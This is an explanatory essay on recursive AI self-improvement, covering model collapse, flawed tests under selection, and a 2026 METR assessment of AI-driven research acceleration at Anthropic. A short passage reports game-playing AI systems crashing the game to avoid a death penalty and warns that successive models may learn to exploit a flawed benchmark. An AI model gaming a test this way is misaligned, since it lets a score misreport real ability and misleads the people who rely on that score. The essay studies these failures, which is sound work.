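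Engineers who build AI today rely on tests, and an AI could do the same. It could also prove something narrower, such as that its successor can't write to a particular file. The obstacle therefore applies to agents that insist on a general proof. It doesn't prevent self-improvement, but it means trust in a successor will probably have to rest partly on evidence, which can be wrong.

### Learning from a model's own output

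A successor can also inherit its predecessor's mistakes. Developers increasingly train models on text that earlier models wrote, and each round can lose information or add errors.

Suppose one in a thousand documents in a model's training data describes a rare technique, and the model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. Even if the model describes the technique at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 documents mentions it. The successor then never learns about the technique and can't pass it on.

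In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on encyclopaedia articles, used its output to train the next version, and repeated the process. The text became steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in each round's training data, the decline was minor.

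In that experiment, most or all of the old data disappeared in each round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead kept everything and added new model-written text to it, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Their analysis of a simple statistical model shows why this helps. If each generation learns only from the previous one's output, every round adds the same amount of error:

1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …

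If the data accumulate, each round's errors make up a smaller part of the total, and the error stays below

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its original level, however many rounds there are. This prevents collapse but doesn't make later models better than the first.

Improvement requires information from outside the model, such as a test that rejects bad answers. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones. About 95% of the accepted answers are then correct, so a successor trained on them can learn from much better data than its predecessor usually produces. But if the model checks its own answers and accepts 90% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones, only 53% of the accepted answers are correct.

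Chen and colleagues call this second kind of process a self-confirming loop. They cite a finding that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. They also describe a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved style, fluency and terminology and did less to correct the meaning.

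Even a perfect checker can't select a correct answer that the model never produces. If one method solves most of the problems, most of the accepted answers will also use it, and a successor trained on them may forget other methods. To prevent this, developers have to supply new kinds of problems and keep unusual solutions.

### Improving the wrong thing

A test can also measure something other than what its designers want. Salib describes game-playing AI systems whose designers penalised them for being killed. Some learned to crash the game just before they lost.

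Selection makes such flaws more important. Suppose a laboratory tests many possible changes to a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If real improvements and errors in the score both follow bell curves and are independent, the share of the winner's apparent gain that is real is, on average,

variance of real improvement / (variance of real improvement + variance of error)

The share is a half if improvements and errors have the same spread, but only a tenth if the errors have three times the spread. Testing more changes increases the gain without changing the share. If a few changes can raise the score enormously by cheating, testing more changes makes it more likely that one of those gets the highest score.

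Retesting the winning model removes errors that come from luck, but not those that come from a flaw in the test, such as a bonus for confident wrong answers. If every generation has to pass the same flawed test, later models may become very good at exploiting it. Developers can reduce the problem by changing their tests, keeping some of them secret and checking whether users' results improve along with test scores.

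A high score on ordinary tasks may not measure the ability that matters for recursive self-improvement. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that an AI can produce better and better agents while its skill at producing them stays the same. This could happen if the AI keeps running a fixed training method for longer. A company could measure that skill directly by giving an old model and a new one the same starting system and budget, then comparing the successors they build.

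## What measurements inside AI companies show so far

A small team from the evaluation group METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. It is the closest outsiders have come to measuring the feedback that recursive self-improvement depends on, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version.

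### What METR saw

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

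METR learned when each unreleased model became available to most employees (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), but it did not test those models itself. The availability dates put the unreleased models on the same timeline as the released ones.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR lists the information it saw but could not disclose, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check.

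### About twice the old pace

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one that a program or a language model can grade.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
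|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including the redacted evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

The interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate anywhere within the range in the second row, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmarks alone are therefore consistent with almost no acceleration.

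METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster.

The pace can also double without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score across all developers sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In another analysis, Epoch AI compared how well several curves predicted new data on four measures of progress. Two separate straight lines did best on three of them. A new training method could produce that pattern by raising the pace once.

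### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the largest. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

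AI still mostly helps human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but researchers described "signs of life".

METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Chan and Huamani (2026), writing for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, made the stronger claim that METR found no bottlenecks, such as limits on computing power or data, holding Anthropic back. Under Lorica's weaker wording, a chip shortage could still slow research somewhat while it continues to accelerate.

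This counts against the view that compute and data would stop an acceleration almost as soon as it began. It does not show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout. The analysis of bottlenecks is redacted, so Ege Erdil and others who expect bottlenecks to limit the acceleration have to rely on METR's account of it.

### Anthropic's own threshold

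In August, Anthropic had described a smaller effect. It stated in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was a speed-up factor of just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

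In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and it concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. An earlier risk report, from February, relied partly on a staff survey. In its review of that report, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk.

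The threshold matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation by AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, interpreted its findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

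In early November, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met it. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the policy counts expectations as well as observations, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without agreeing that its progress had already doubled, so the declaration doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

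### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

Researchers improve only the software, while capability also depends on how much compute goes into training. Suppose software normally supplies a share s of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and overall progress doubles, software has to improve faster by a factor of

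1 + 1/s

which is 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra starts from about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Labour is only one input to better software, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that pace would then take four or nine times as much labour, respectively.

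Finally, ideas get harder to find. A laboratory whose software improves 2.5 times as fast as before does fifteen months' work in six months, then faces the problems of month sixteen with the staff and chips of month seven. AI's help has to keep growing to hold the new pace, so Cotra estimates that the uplift needed by now is about tenfold. By this she means giving a researcher ten days of working time for each day that passes, which is worth more than a team of ten.

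The result depends heavily on METR's uncertain starting figure. The table below repeats the first two steps, with software supplying half of normal progress and AI causing 80% of the speed-up.

| Overall pace | Software pace with AI's contribution alone | Uplift to labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 2 times | 2.6 times | 7 times |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

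None of the three paces would have surprised METR, so the data fit anything from a modest to an enormous uplift.

The same arithmetic can roughly test the compute sceptics' model. A 2.6-fold speed-up in software from AI labour would rule out the strictest version, in which unlimited labour at most doubles research effort. It would be consistent with a ρ of −0.4, the figure Epoch AI borrowed from factories, but at that value a threefold speed-up would take about 22 times the labour instead of nine. METR's lower figure of 1.3 is consistent with every version.

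Cotra notes that her estimate is consistent with those of Anthropic's staff, who in October put their own speed-up from the best internal model at about twelvefold on average. Those figures came from informal emoji polls in the company's chat, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools partly explained that result, and Anthropic's staff have plenty of experience, but the trial is still a reason to give the agreement little weight.

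### Eight times as much code

Thomas Kwa, who also works at METR, had approached the question from the other end in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much more research this represents. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, the simplest model gives

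uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The estimated productivity gain hardly changes if coding and other work are poor substitutes, because people adjust how they spend their time. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers would have moved time away from coding. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding about 23 times as fast, and the time saved would still leave them 2.75 times as productive. If code is instead a good substitute for other work, they would spend nearly all day coding. A fourfold gain in coding speed would then be enough to produce that much code, and they would be about 3.1 times as productive.

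If coding takes half the workday and every piece of code also needs a fixed amount of other human work, even instant coding could at most double code output. An eightfold increase is therefore evidence against this strictest kind of human bottleneck, at least if the code is useful.

Some of the extra code written with AI may not reflect extra progress. In METR's 2025 trial, by a rough estimate, developers wrote 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this, and allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers Kwa's estimate to about two. People also build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project. Kwa settles on about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and adds that others at METR disagree.

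Much of the gap between 2.5 and Cotra's ten comes from a difference in what is being measured. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research rises with labour to the power 0.55. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 would double its speed. But Cotra is looking for a doubling of all progress, including the part that comes from growing training compute, so research has to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast. By Kwa's formula, that requires an uplift of five to seven, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find.

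The rest of the gap may be real, because Kwa's data end in June, before Anthropic's newest models, and leave out help with anything except code. But in his model, an eightfold increase in code produces a tenfold uplift only if researchers also get through about twelve times as much of their other work. It is hard to believe that meetings, reading and deciding what to try have sped up that much.

Outside estimates have risen quickly. Early in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up by about 1.6 times. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

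### Can the loop sustain itself?

A faster pace is not the same as a pace that keeps rising by itself. In September, Cunningham and colleagues defined self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even if staff, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. For that, the returns to research (r) and two other factors have to multiply to more than 1:

r × (ECI points per doubling of efficiency) × (doublings of research effort per ECI point) > 1

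If r is 1, their threshold of 15% more research effort per ECI point corresponds to about five points for each doubling of efficiency. Five 15% increases double the research effort (1.15⁵ ≈ 2), which is just enough to find the next doubling of efficiency as quickly as the last one.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per index point, because AI had reportedly made engineers about four times as productive while the index rose by 16 points, and 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. At that rate, a five-point rise increases research effort by only 54%. The three factors then multiply to about 0.62, so progress would slow down if the staff and stock of chips stayed fixed.

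This finding is compatible with METR's doubling, which does not require a feedback loop strong enough to run by itself, because Anthropic's staff and chips have kept growing. Similarly, in Fermi's reactor, a pile with a k of 0.62 cannot keep a reaction going, but with a steady source of neutrons beside it, the output settles at 1/(1 − 0.62), or about 2.6 times what the source alone provides. In the simplest version of the research model, with r at 1, growth in staff and chips takes the place of the neutron source, and a feedback of 0.62 would eventually make software improve about 2.6 times as fast as before. Cotra's first step gives nearly the same figure, though the match between such rough numbers may be luck.

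Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That depends on the feedback loop getting stronger, which may be happening. Cunningham and colleagues say their 9% figure is an average since coding agents appeared, and that there is ample evidence the return has been rising recently.

The weakest input is the uplift, which comes from what people report about their own work. Small changes to it matter a great deal.

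| Assumption | Gain in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points | 9% |
| Kwa's uplift of 2.5 over 16 points | 6% |
| Fourfold uplift to labour only, with experiments counting for half | 4% |
| Cotra's tenfold uplift over 16 points | 15% |
| Cotra's tenfold uplift over 25 points | 10% |

The last two rows differ because a larger uplift is weaker evidence if the models had to improve more to provide it. Anthropic's models have presumably gained more than 16 points by now, so Cotra's figure alone does not show that the loop has passed the threshold.

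The value of r is almost as uncertain. Published estimates of r vary by more than 60%, and if r were 60% higher, 9% a point would be enough. Cotra, Kwa and Cunningham all work at METR, so their disagreements are not three independent checks.

The figures Cunningham and colleagues would most like AI companies to publish include how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but they are redacted, so outsiders can't use them to repeat the calculation.

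### Ceilings, rivals and messy work

A doubling in the pace of progress is evidence about whether ideas, chips or human attention are holding research back now. It doesn't show how high any eventual limit is, because growth far below a limit looks the same however high the limit is. Benchmarks also have a maximum score. Anthropic's models already answer most of the questions correctly on a growing number of benchmarks, so scores could level off while the models keep improving.

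The assessment also covers only one company and says little about how rivals affect its choices. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, which would have given some evidence of whether competition takes compute away from safety work. Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached a conclusion. On 12 September, during the assessment, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improved its models. In October, Anthropic was still progressing at about twice its earlier speed. A developer with close rivals might well behave like this, but a few weeks is also too short for a change of plan to show up in the models.

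METR is uncertain how far its findings apply to messy work, where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right. In April, Anthropic reported that the speed-up from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was concentrated in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement. The models also became less efficient on TasteVal when researchers hid the scoring rule, which likewise suggests that they help less with research judgement.

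Revenue is a measure that does not depend on graded tasks, because customers pay for what they find useful. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 it covers. This does not necessarily mean that useful work is accelerating sharply. Todd finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, even if neither company's growth speeds up.
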